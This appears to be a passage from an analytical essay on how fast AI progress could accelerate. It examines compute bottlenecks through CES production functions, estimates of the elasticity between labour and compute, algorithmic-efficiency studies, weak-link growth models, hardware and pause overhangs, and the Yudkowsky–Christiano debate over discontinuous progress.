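Here Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is computing power and L is research labour, which may be human or AI. All three are multiples of their present values, so they start at 1. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and at the starting point one percent more compute raises the pace by α percent. The exponent ρ describes how easily labour and compute can replace each other. At ρ = 1, labour can replace compute completely. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1 − α), and more labour always helps, though less and less. When ρ is below zero, Y has a ceiling. With K held at 1, L^ρ approaches zero as L grows without limit, and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). If α is one half and ρ is −0.2, the ceiling is 2⁵, or 32.

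Economists often state substitutability as the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). It is the percentage by which a company that minimises its costs changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by one percent. Amdahl's law is the special case with ρ = −1, where α is the share of the work that doesn't speed up. With equal weights and fixed compute, the formula gives these speed-ups:

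| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

A forecast of what unlimited AI labour could do therefore depends heavily on the exact value of the elasticity, which is poorly known. Raising the elasticity from 0.83 to 0.91 raises the ceiling from 32 to 1,024. The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. At ρ = −0.2, it is 98 with a weight of 0.4 and 13 with a weight of 0.6.

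The formula gives predictions specific enough to be proved false, but early observations test it poorly. After a tenfold increase in labour, every value of ρ from −0.4 to 0 implies a speed-up between 2.4 and 3.2, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to distinguish these confidently. The predictions differ widely after a thousandfold increase, but a company with a thousand times its present research labour may already be in the takeoff.

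### Davidson's objections

Davidson discussed this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that he describes as rough. He was responding to the research institute Epoch AI, which had cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If the same value applied to AI research, even unlimited AI labour would make software progress less than six times as fast. Epoch knew of no good estimate for AI research and offered manufacturing only as an example. Davidson says economists' estimates of ρ generally range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum speed-up between 2-fold and 100-fold.

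He thinks these estimates are weak evidence about AI because they often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while a takeoff would change it by several factors of ten. Under the formula, doubling labour raises output by a factor of 1.38 if ρ = −0.4 and 1.41 if ρ = 0. Data from such a narrow range can hardly distinguish these values, let alone show whether the formula still holds at a thousand times the labour.

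Estimates over longer periods also find more substitutability. This may be because firms eventually invent methods that make good use of whatever input has become plentiful, an explanation Davidson takes from the economist Charles Jones. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. But they may need slow experiments to find out whether a new way of doing research works.

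Another objection is that the estimates describe adding more workers, whereas a takeoff would also supply cleverer and faster ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how fast progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, a sixfold speed-up is more than unlimited labour could achieve. These are guesses by eight people, but they suggest that insiders don't believe in a ceiling that low.

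Davidson relies most on his view that a ceiling below 10 is implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because abundant clever labour could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale and optimise every part of the system. From this he concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. This reverses Epoch's method, which derived a ceiling from ρ. His estimate therefore restates his judgement about AI research, and the formula adds no evidence for it. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

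His other main point is that there may be several ways to improve AI, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, build better software around existing models, or have AI generate its own training data. But as with other arguments from many paths, the paths may share a requirement. If researchers have to confirm each improvement on a very large model before building on it, all of the paths need the same scarce compute.

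He estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. The event is precisely defined, though the range of probabilities is wide. He expects compute to limit progress only after software has already improved a great deal.

A critic of the note objected that using the formula means taking today's balance of labour and compute for granted. Someone at a company with OpenAI's computers and one slow researcher could set both inputs to 1, choose equal weights and a ρ of −0.5, and calculate that adding any number of brilliant researchers would make progress at most four times as fast. That is absurd, because OpenAI already progresses far more than four times as fast as such a company would.

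Davidson answered that equal weights are reasonable today, when companies pay a great deal for top researchers and those researchers keep asking for more compute. He said they are not reasonable for the imaginary company, where more compute would be nearly worthless. The formula can represent this with a lower weight on compute. If that weight is only 1 percent, the ceiling at ρ = −0.5 is 10,000 instead of 4. Using the formula therefore requires evidence for the weight as well as for ρ.

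The critic also made a stronger argument, based on history. Compute for AI experiments has grown about 100 million-fold since 2012, by the critic's estimate, while research labour has grown perhaps a thousandfold. If both inputs mattered equally in 2012 and ρ were −0.4, one percent more compute would now speed up research by only about 0.01 percent, and companies would have little reason to buy it for that purpose. At −0.2, the figure would be 0.09 percent. Davidson accepted this as a reason to doubt values of ρ below −0.2 in the simple formula. He thought the argument was much weaker if the scarce input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, rather than total compute, because that number hasn't grown dramatically.

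### Four laboratories and two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. A company that minimizes its research costs will respond by using more compute per employee, and the elasticity can be inferred from how much more it uses. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, an elasticity of 1 implies twice as much compute per employee, an elasticity of 2 implies four times as much, and an elasticity of 0 implies no change.

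In the simplest version, with labour and compute as inputs, they estimate an elasticity of 2.58. Labour and compute would then be good substitutes, and there would be no ceiling. In the other version, the inputs are labour and near-frontier experiments. They define the number of these experiments as research compute divided by the compute used for training, multiplied by a constant for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. As training runs grow, each near-frontier experiment takes more compute. This version yields an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

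The choice between the two versions matters far more than the statistical noise. Allowing for errors in the data, the standard errors are about 0.66 for the compute version and 0.42 for the experiments version. Two standard errors below the compute estimate is 1.3, which still means no ceiling. Two standard errors above the experiments estimate is 0.74, which means a ceiling of about 7 with equal weights.

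Whitfill and Wu give one reason to distrust the compute version. If it were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate, but doing so changed it completely. The experiments version may also be wrong, and its data are especially weak. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year.

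So the number of near-frontier experiments, the input whose scarcity is in question, never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The regression also uses training compute to help explain research compute per employee, even though research compute is always exactly a third of training compute. Relative prices can therefore explain only the number of employees, and the headcounts include sales and office staff.

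In their model, an elasticity below one rules out an explosion driven by software alone, unless discoveries make further discoveries so much easier that human researchers alone could set one off. The dispute could therefore depend on whether each of these companies spent 20 or 50 percent of its compute on research in, say, 2021. The companies presumably know the split, and releasing it for a few past years would do them little harm and would improve the estimate more than any refinement of the statistics.

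### Whether small experiments can replace large ones

If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, near-frontier experiments are not a bottleneck. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on this. The researchers started from an earlier estimate that language models' algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, they trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured the compute each needed to predict text equally well. Most innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together they improved it by a factor of 7.9, which includes the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, the design of today's language models. Multiplying the separate gains would have suggested a factor of 21.7.

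These gains are much too small to account for a factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to a few innovations that save more compute the larger the training run. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. They extrapolated this trend to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated a 3,360-fold total gain. The switch to the Transformer, together with a better rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its training data, accounts for a factor of about 1,300, or 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

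Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. With fixed hardware, a company's training runs can't keep growing, so it would stop getting the extra efficiency gains that come with larger runs. The production function omits this effect because it includes compute only as an input to experiments, not as something that makes the resulting discoveries more valuable.

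The study gives mixed evidence on the value of small experiments. Its largest model had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, yet a series of such models showed the Transformer's lead over the LSTM growing with scale. That result supports Davidson. But the 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and data was wrong partly because it was based on small models, and other researchers corrected it only in 2022. The figure of 3,360 also comes from a long extrapolation that nobody has checked by training a huge LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two designs' trends by 25 percent either way, the two large innovations still accounted for most of the gain. Their study stops at 2023, before developers relied heavily on training models to reason step by step.

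They also found that the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. In a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same modern variant of the design, efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against the LSTM. The same models are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so that comparison shows no progress. Anyone who predicts that a bottleneck will slow algorithmic progress has to name the baseline beforehand, or they can choose one later that makes the prediction come true.

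### Weak links

A formula with two inputs leaves out the possibility that AI takes over more of the work over time. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model the economy as a large number of tasks, each of which people or machines can do. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks below one, which makes every task a "weak link", so even unlimited output of most tasks leaves total output finite because the remaining tasks limit it. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 percent of the productivity growth between then and 2023 wouldn't have happened, even with machines improving as fast as they did. Improving machines at the tasks they already do soon stops helping much, and most of the benefit comes from using machines for new tasks.

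In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation produces ideas, which produce more automation, so growth accelerates. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If it makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060. The equations are the same in both cases, so whether they predict a slow or a fast takeoff depends on which history Jones and Tonetti extrapolate. They had to estimate which tasks machines took over each year by querying an AI research tool. They call this measurement heroic and label the paper preliminary.

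*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) illustrates bottlenecks with the desktop computer. It has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its users are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to calculate. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) takes Jones's essay as grounds for expecting modest growth in the medium term. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between economists and AI companies to how seriously each side takes weak links.

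At least one critic instead disputes how quickly AI will learn the remaining tasks. Bayesian Investor (*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, 2026) reports that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest of Jones's scenarios, but expects at least 30 percent because automation will, in Bayesian Investor's view, come sooner than Jones assumes. Both sides have given numbers for 2040, which may come before any takeoff is complete. Weak links also slow benefits more than harms. Jones notes that damaging one link can do great harm, so an AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to worry less about the speed of AI development is therefore safer to follow for AI's economic benefits than for its misuse.

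Tadepalli applies the same structure to AI research. His best guess for the elasticity between research tasks is 0.61, within a range from 0 to 0.83. Over that range, the ceiling in the two-input formula varies from 1 to 32. But in his simulations, the elasticity accounts for only 2 percent of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates on its own, while the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent. The elasticity matters so little because AI keeps taking over tasks. The return on capability has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate on its own, and with his central estimates it is 3.45. If tasks couldn't substitute for one another at all, the return would still be about 1.35.

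But Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments. AI may eventually learn a task that only people can do today, which would remove that bottleneck. It can't remove its need for compute this way, though it may learn to use compute more efficiently. A low elasticity is therefore a much bigger obstacle when compute is scarce than when a human skill is.

### When one bottleneck replaces another

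Bottlenecks can move from one input to another, as when a bakery buys more ovens and then runs short of bakers. Someone who predicts that a shortage of one input will slow progress, then names another input when the first turns out to be plentiful, may be following the facts, but may also be protecting a general belief that something will slow progress. By Lakatos's test, the revised prediction is legitimate if it predicts something new.

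Training data is a documented case. In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI forecast that developers would exhaust the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they widened the forecast to cover all public text written by people and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. They had concluded that carefully filtered web pages work about as well as books and other edited sources, and that developers can train on the same text several times. Other researchers had tested repetition separately and found that up to four passes over a text are almost as good as new text. The revision passes Lakatos's test because it rested on claims that others could check and gave new dates. Its six-year window also made the forecast more flexible.

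Running out of human-written text would not necessarily slow AI down. Developers also train models on problems whose solutions a computer can check, which requires no new human writing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that it lets models learn more from the same amount of data. If so, data may never be a bottleneck, even though the supply is finite. A forecast that data will slow AI therefore needs an estimate of how much AI would slow once text runs out, which the date of exhaustion doesn't provide.

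In the argument about compute, too, one claim can replace another. The original claim was that a fixed stock of hardware limits progress. Davidson pointed out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the number of experiments isn't fixed. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that better algorithms don't increase their number because frontier models become more capable at the same time.

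This reply does make a new prediction. Davidson says the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years earlier, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but he says it didn't. This is a fair test in principle, but the data are too poor to decide it. Nobody has published the number of near-frontier experiments at any company, and a company that kept spending a constant share of its compute on them could have maintained its number while the world total fell. The number of researchers also rose over the same years, which might have made up for a shortage of experiments. Whether algorithmic progress slowed also depends on the baseline. So the replacement was legitimate, but it is unconfirmed. A company could test it much better by assigning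 compute budgets to its research teams at random.

The "normal technology" view makes it easier to replace one bottleneck with another. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the parts of a job that AI speeds up are repeatedly not the bottlenecks, and that the real bottlenecks are hard to remove because of regulation or other outside constraints. That may well be true of many jobs, but if they identify the bottleneck only after AI has failed to help, they can always find one. To test the claim, they could choose a job such as contract review, name its slowest step in advance, and predict how little the job will speed up when AI does everything else.

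Prices are another way to check a claimed bottleneck. In Jones and Tonetti's model, when machines make a task plentiful, its share of total spending falls and the share of the scarce tasks rises. So someone who says that electric power has replaced chips as the bottleneck in AI should expect companies to pay more for power and less for additional chips. They should also expect some of the chips that companies already own to sit idle for lack of power. If companies keep paying high prices for chips that they can plug in and use, chips are still scarce.

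## Overhangs, and whether unused resources make progress sudden

Chips that stand idle for lack of power are a small overhang, because their owner could put them all to work as soon as a power line reached the building. Arguments about takeoff concern bigger stocks. People use the word "overhang" for at least three of them:

| Kind | What piles up | Unit | What releases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware overhang | Computers beyond those that the first human-level AI needs | Number of copies they could run | The missing software |
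| Pause overhang | Hardware improvements that developers may not yet use for training | Factor by which affordable training compute exceeds the largest run before the pause | The end of the restriction |
| Capability overhang | Abilities that a released model has but its users don't draw on | No agreed unit | Better tools, larger budgets, practice |

Shulman and Sandberg described hardware overhang in 2010 as a consequence of slow progress in software. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called it a "computing overhang" in 2012, and Bostrom discussed it in *Superintelligence* (2014). The number of copies of an AI that the available hardware could run measures the size of the overhang, but running that many may not be the best use of the hardware. Machines that could run 1,000 copies might instead run ten at a hundred times the speed.

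A capability overhang is harder to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor's report of how few people used ChatGPT's "thinking" models suggests that there was one, but measuring it would require comparing typical use with the best possible use, which nobody knows. This makes the claim hard to falsify. A surprising result from an old model would be taken as evidence of an overhang, but the lack of such results wouldn't rule one out, because the ability may still be hidden.

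One partial test for hidden ability in an old model is to spend far more on it than its users normally do. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each to speed up the training of a small language model. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both released in 2025, found no speedup that held up when re-tested. The newer GPT-5.5 made training about 1 percent faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5 percent faster. On this task, a large budget revealed no hidden ability in the older models, though better tools might have done so.

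Releasing a capability overhang changes what people get out of AI, but not what the best system can do. It could make AI's effects on the economy sudden, but it would speed up AI research only if researchers had also been making poor use of their models.

### From spare hardware to a sudden takeoff

The argument that a hardware overhang would lead to a sudden takeoff assumes that there is a stock of suitable hardware when human-level AI arrives, that a single missing piece of software is all that stops people from using it, that this piece arrives all at once, and that no weaker system has used the stock before then.

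The easiest of these claims to defend is that a stock of resources exists. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's machines could run millions of AI researchers, although the company would have to divert the machines from other uses.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a forum post that maps the disagreements about takeoff, separates cases by whether hardware or software is the last piece to arrive. If it is hardware, progress jumps only if an AI with almost enough compute is much less capable than one with enough. If it is software, the size of the jump depends on how many breakthroughs remain. The post counts up to two new paradigms and nine smaller breakthroughs as few, and more than ten paradigms or a hundred breakthroughs as a huge number. For simplicity, it assumes the breakthroughs are all about the same size.

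Suppose AI still needs Davidson's 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, and all of it has to come from better software. If four equal discoveries remain, each multiplies effective compute by ten. If a hundred remain, each adds about 10 percent, which is too little for the last one to count as sudden. The post cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who named four areas in which AI needs conceptual breakthroughs, including understanding language or common sense. Language models have since made much of that progress over many generations, so at least one of the four large steps turned out to be many smaller ones.

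Some inventions do almost nothing until they are complete, a pattern the post calls "missing gears". Its example is whole brain emulation, the simulation of a particular brain on a computer. An emulation that is 99 percent complete presumably doesn't have 99 percent of the brain's abilities. Current AI systems don't seem to fit this pattern, since developers have sold one incomplete version after another.

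In a 2019 forum discussion, one participant objected that any AI that becomes powerful by exploiting spare hardware should have a predecessor with slightly worse algorithms or training data. That predecessor could run on the same machines and would start to use up the spare hardware. Another participant replied that a conceptual breakthrough might have no weaker version. In that case, AIs without the insight couldn't exploit the hardware, and the first AI with it would be the sudden advance.

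The reply works only if a breakthrough is something that a system either has or lacks. The Transformer is probably the best candidate in recent AI, and its history partly supports each side. Researchers had been adding its central mechanism, attention, to older designs since 2014, so weaker versions already existed. But those designs read text one word at a time, and only the Transformer, introduced in 2017, could make full use of chips that do many calculations in parallel. Even then, developers took years to scale it up, and each successive model used more of the available hardware.

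Text is a clearer case. Bostrom also wrote of a "content overhang", the books and web pages an AI could absorb once it understood them. He argued that an AI that reached human level before reading them could then improve quickly. Instead, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web text in 2019, though the model could barely keep to a subject, and later models were trained on more and more text. Systems well below human level have used up much of this stock, as the 2019 objection would predict.

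An overhang also can't cause a jump by itself. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats it as enlarging a jump that has another cause, because developers who approach human level slowly can use up the spare hardware along the way. If the first human-level AI needs all of its developer's machines and algorithms then become 2.55 times as efficient each year, those machines can run 1,000 copies after about seven years. For them to run 1,000 copies on the first day, a single discovery would have to raise efficiency as much as seven years of ordinary progress.

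The broad form of the argument is hard to refute, because there may always be a decisive piece that nobody has found yet. To make the argument specific, a proponent would have to name the piece, for instance the ability to keep learning from experience after training, and predict how much more a system with it could do on the same chips. The first crude version of the piece would then test that prediction. If it gave a small gain, and better versions gave further small gains, the piece would not be the kind that makes progress sudden.

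### What piles up during a pause

Suppose governments banned all progress in AI capabilities for five years while chips kept improving. When the ban ended, developers could immediately train much larger models, and capabilities might quickly catch up to their old trend. Safety researchers would then have less time with each generation of models than if progress had never stopped. This is an argument against a pause even for people who care only about safety.

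In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for precedents and reported finding none. He used the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly record a technology's cost and output over time, and the 21 case studies from AI Impacts' work on discontinuities. He searched several hundred graphs for steady growth, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. When he found that pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether a better input explained the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

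The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war diverted industry to other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and large gains resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Engines had kept improving in the meantime, and jet engines, developed for military aircraft, had become widely available to private buyers after 1958. Speeds rose very fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend, and then progress stopped again. Few people put much money into the record. With more at stake, somebody might have built a jet car sooner, and the jump would have been smaller.

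Optical cables fit the expected shape better. Moving from the third generation of cables to the fourth took three changes that worked only in combination, so the fourth came late and brought unusually rapid growth. Heninger sets this case aside because no outside event caused the pause. It is still an example of the "missing gears" pattern that the hardware argument relies on, though growth only caught up with the old trend. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast growth, as engineers exhausted one design and invented the next.

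American Prohibition lasted from 1920 to 1933 and then ended completely. Heninger found no usable figures for the cost of making alcohol before and after it, but people drank less after Prohibition than before, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Readers proposed another case, the naval treaties that limited warship building between the world wars. One set of figures seems to show the American navy catching up after the treaties ended, but most other great powers' navies show no such pattern. The figures also contain large errors, and the approach of another war would explain the shipbuilding without any overhang.

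Heninger deliberately defined "progress" and "input" loosely to catch as many cases as possible, which makes his failure to find good ones more telling. But only a technology that an outside event stopped can test the idea, and he doesn't say how many of his graphs contain such a stop, so the rate of overhangs is unknown. One partial overhang would be a rate of 20 percent if there were five stops and 2 percent if there were fifty.

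A reader's comment on the AI Impacts article objects that many technologies may have developed no overhang because they were limited by research on the technology itself, which stops during a pause. If AI is limited by compute, that limit will keep easing during a pause, because compute will get cheaper whether or not anyone trains frontier models. The land speed record supports this objection, since it was the only case that partly caught up and it depended heavily on an outside input.

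Published growth rates give a rough estimate of how large an overhang a pause would create. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach estimates that the computation a dollar buys rose about tenfold between 2019 and 2024. At that rate, developers could train with ten times as much compute for the same money after a five-year pause. According to Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, mostly because companies spend more, so a tenfold increase equals only about a year and a half of ordinary growth.

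The stock would be much larger if companies kept buying chips during the pause to run the models they already had. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 390, equal to about four years of growth in training compute. Even then, developers would have roughly three to eight times less compute than if training runs had kept growing for all five years. But a jump worth four years gives society much less time to adapt than a jump worth a year and a half.

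Heninger doubts that chips would keep improving at their old rate under a ban. AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only one for Google's specialised AI chips, so a ban would reduce the reason to develop better ones. Very fast cars, by contrast, made no difference to the market for jet engines. The drop in demand for chips would depend on the ban's terms. If it stopped only the training of new models, companies would still want chips to serve their customers.

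He also doubts that a ban would end cleanly, because regulations are easier to pass than to repeal. In 1974 the American National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar the next year replaced the halt with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before 1974. Investors and students may lose interest in a field during a ban, and trained people take longer to return than money. To show how others think about such cases, Heninger uses nuclear power, whose building costs fell in the 1960s and then rose as safety rules multiplied. Its advocates expect looser rules to cut costs about tenfold. If an overhang had been building up along the 1960s trend, they should expect costs to fall about a million-fold.

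Heninger concludes that after a pause, AI progress would be more likely to resume at a similar or slower rate than to catch up, though he still considers an overhang plausible. His reasons are more about politics and investment than technology, so they apply less to a short pause with a fixed end date, during which companies keep their staff and chip orders.

Algorithmic improvements could also accumulate unused if a ban covered large training runs but left researchers free to work on paper and on small models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With compute at 10 and efficiency at 1,000, capability is 10 × 10, or 100, and better algorithms add nothing. If compute then rises to 100, capability rises to 100 × 100, or 10,000. Ten times the compute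 makes the system a hundred times as capable because it also puts to use algorithmic efficiency that had accumulated earlier.

There is also reason to expect the stock of algorithms waiting for more compute to be small. People have little incentive to look for algorithms that need more compute than anyone has, and couldn't confirm that they work. Researchers limited to small training runs would probably get better at small training runs instead. The same reasoning weakens the case for a large hardware overhang. If researchers find the algorithms for each scale of hardware only once they can experiment at that scale, the software can't have been available long before the hardware, though it could still come long after.

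### Measuring an overhang after the event

People can measure an overhang only after they have built a system and then learned to build it with less compute. They can then calculate how much more the original hardware could have done. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 developers needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to match GPT-2 or a similar model fell by a factor of 5 to 100 from 2019 to 2023.

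In the longest such series for language models, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, training time fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of 2.55 a year. The figure appears to come from an estimate by Parker Whitfill, a co-author of the paper. A note by METR (2026) cites his estimate that training on fixed hardware became 707 times as fast. Training sped up partly because it needed fewer calculations and partly because the same chip did more of them per second. The number of calculations fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27 to 41 over seven years.

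Training costs give a similar figure, but for a different reason. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), calculated that training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026. This 600-fold fall, about 2.5-fold a year, partly reflects cheaper hardware, which is irrelevant to what the machines of 2019 could have done. If hardware prices fell tenfold, as Gundlach estimates, everything else accounts for a roughly 60-fold fall.

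OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's chips in a week. If the methods of 2026 had cut the training time on those chips by a factor of 27, the job would have taken about six hours and cost $1,600. A factor of 700 would have cut it to 14 minutes and $61. There was therefore a hardware overhang in 2019 in the limited sense that, with 2026 methods, the same chips could have trained somewhere between 27 and 700 models as good as GPT-2 in that week.

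The upper figure is probably too high for that purpose. It comes from the smallest version of GPT-2, while OpenAI's week of training produced the largest. Some of the improvements are programs written for Nvidia's H100 chips, which didn't exist in 2019. But the saving might grow with model size, as the Transformer's did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

None of these figures shows that 2019 hardware was enough for human-level AI, or even for the models of 2026. Suppose the first AI able to do research unaided needs 100,000 times as much compute as anyone could afford in 2019. If better algorithms later cut that requirement 700-fold, it would still be about 140 times what anyone could afford in 2019. The figures measure how far a requirement fell after someone met it, but a forecast depends on how high the requirement is to begin with.

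The records behind the 700-fold figure do offer evidence of how suddenly an overhang gets used up. Much of it comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight H100 chips. The text and the chips stay the same, so nearly all the progress must come from better software. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to less than two in 82 records, an average of about 4 percent per record. None of the records since January 2025 contributed more than 8 percent. One contestant told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

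The hardware argument describes this situation, in which hardware is plentiful and insight is scarce, yet no single insight unlocked the unused capacity. METR sorted the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times as fast, by how original each one's main idea was. Ideas it rated shallow or moderate account for a factor of 21, leaving a factor of about 1.5 for deep ones. Adopting techniques that already existed elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, more than either adapting old ideas or inventing new ones. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, made with the help of an AI model. The contest also started from a modern Transformer, so it can't show what an entirely new design would do.

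But many small steps need not take long. METR estimates very roughly that people put 1,650 hours into the speedrun, or about ten months of full-time work for one person. Ten AI researchers of the same ability, working day and night, could put in as many hours in a week, though they would finish that soon only if they could try ideas in parallel without waiting for experiments. AI could then use up an overhang quickly by finding many small improvements, even if no single missing piece was holding progress back. The agents METR tested are far from this, since the best gained about 1.5 percent before it ran out of useful ideas.

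## Thresholds of capability and of feedback

Anyone who believes in a threshold expects that an agent slightly better than those METR tested might keep finding improvements, but they could mean any of three kinds of threshold. A capability threshold is a level of size, training or design at which a system gains a new ability. A payoff threshold is a level of performance at which an ability becomes much more useful. A feedback threshold is the strength of feedback at which one improvement leads to further improvements at least as large.

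A system can cross one of these thresholds without crossing the others. Suppose an agent can plan and run experiments, but makes so many mistakes that a person has to check everything. If its mistakes become rare enough that no one has to check its work, the agent crosses a payoff threshold without gaining a new ability. It may then make many discoveries and still be below the feedback threshold, if discoveries get harder faster than it gets better at making them.

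People may treat the three as one because human evolution seems to show all of them. Humans gained language and abstract thought, came to dominate other species, and began to build on one another's inventions.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Humans achieve far more than chimpanzees, although their brains have much the same design. Yudkowsky infers that a small change in design can enormously increase ability. He thinks AI developers could come across a similar change, and that systems just short of it may have little effect on the world.

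AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews eleven arguments for a sudden jump, starting with this one. AI Impacts is not sure that individual humans are much cleverer than apes. Humans may owe much of their success to language, which lets a group share and keep its members' inventions. If so, AI may have less to gain from a similar step, because developers already train models on text accumulated over centuries.

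The biological change may not have been small either. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so some people take the comparison as evidence that AI would gain disproportionately from more hardware. AI Impacts answers that if extra hardware helped that much, developers would be using enormous amounts of it long before AI reached human level. At the growth rate Cunningham and colleagues report, developers have tripled training compute about twenty times since 2010, and no single tripling has produced a leap comparable to the one from chimpanzees to humans.

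Christiano instead disputes the step from evolution to AI. Chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection was not favouring technological ability, not because it favoured that ability and failed to produce it. A process can steadily improve the traits it selects for while other traits change abruptly. AI developers select for usefulness throughout, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly.

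The history of technology gives this some support. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports on 38 technological trends. Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while trends in other measures averaged 0.7. Features that were not the main point of an activity also jumped more often than measures of overall performance. The sample is small and Grace's team did not choose it at random, but the pattern is what we would expect from Christiano's reply.

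*Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits his reply into the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along, and the claim that people will keep improving whatever makes AI more capable. The second could fail even if the first is true. For example, developers might concentrate on test scores and sales and neglect a system's ability to keep learning from its own experience. That ability could then lag for years and catch up suddenly once somebody worked on it.

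Yudkowsky answered Christiano in 2021, in an exchange where the two also looked for something to bet on. He argued that it doesn't matter which abilities natural selection favoured. It favoured chipping handaxes, carrying water and outwitting other people, and the resulting brain could also design nuclear power plants. Selection had time to add only a few genes, so he concluded that some compact change to an ape's brain must open up many fields at once, and that AI developers could find its equivalent. He thought Christiano had dismissed the one case they knew about and gone back to an intuition that change is usually smooth.

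Yudkowsky's answer shows that at least one route to general intelligence contains a large step, but not that developers are on such a route. He granted that a different technology might follow a smoother path, and that the usual way of training neural networks goes somewhat in that direction. His argument is then close to a claim that a sudden route exists, and failing to find one can't refute that claim.

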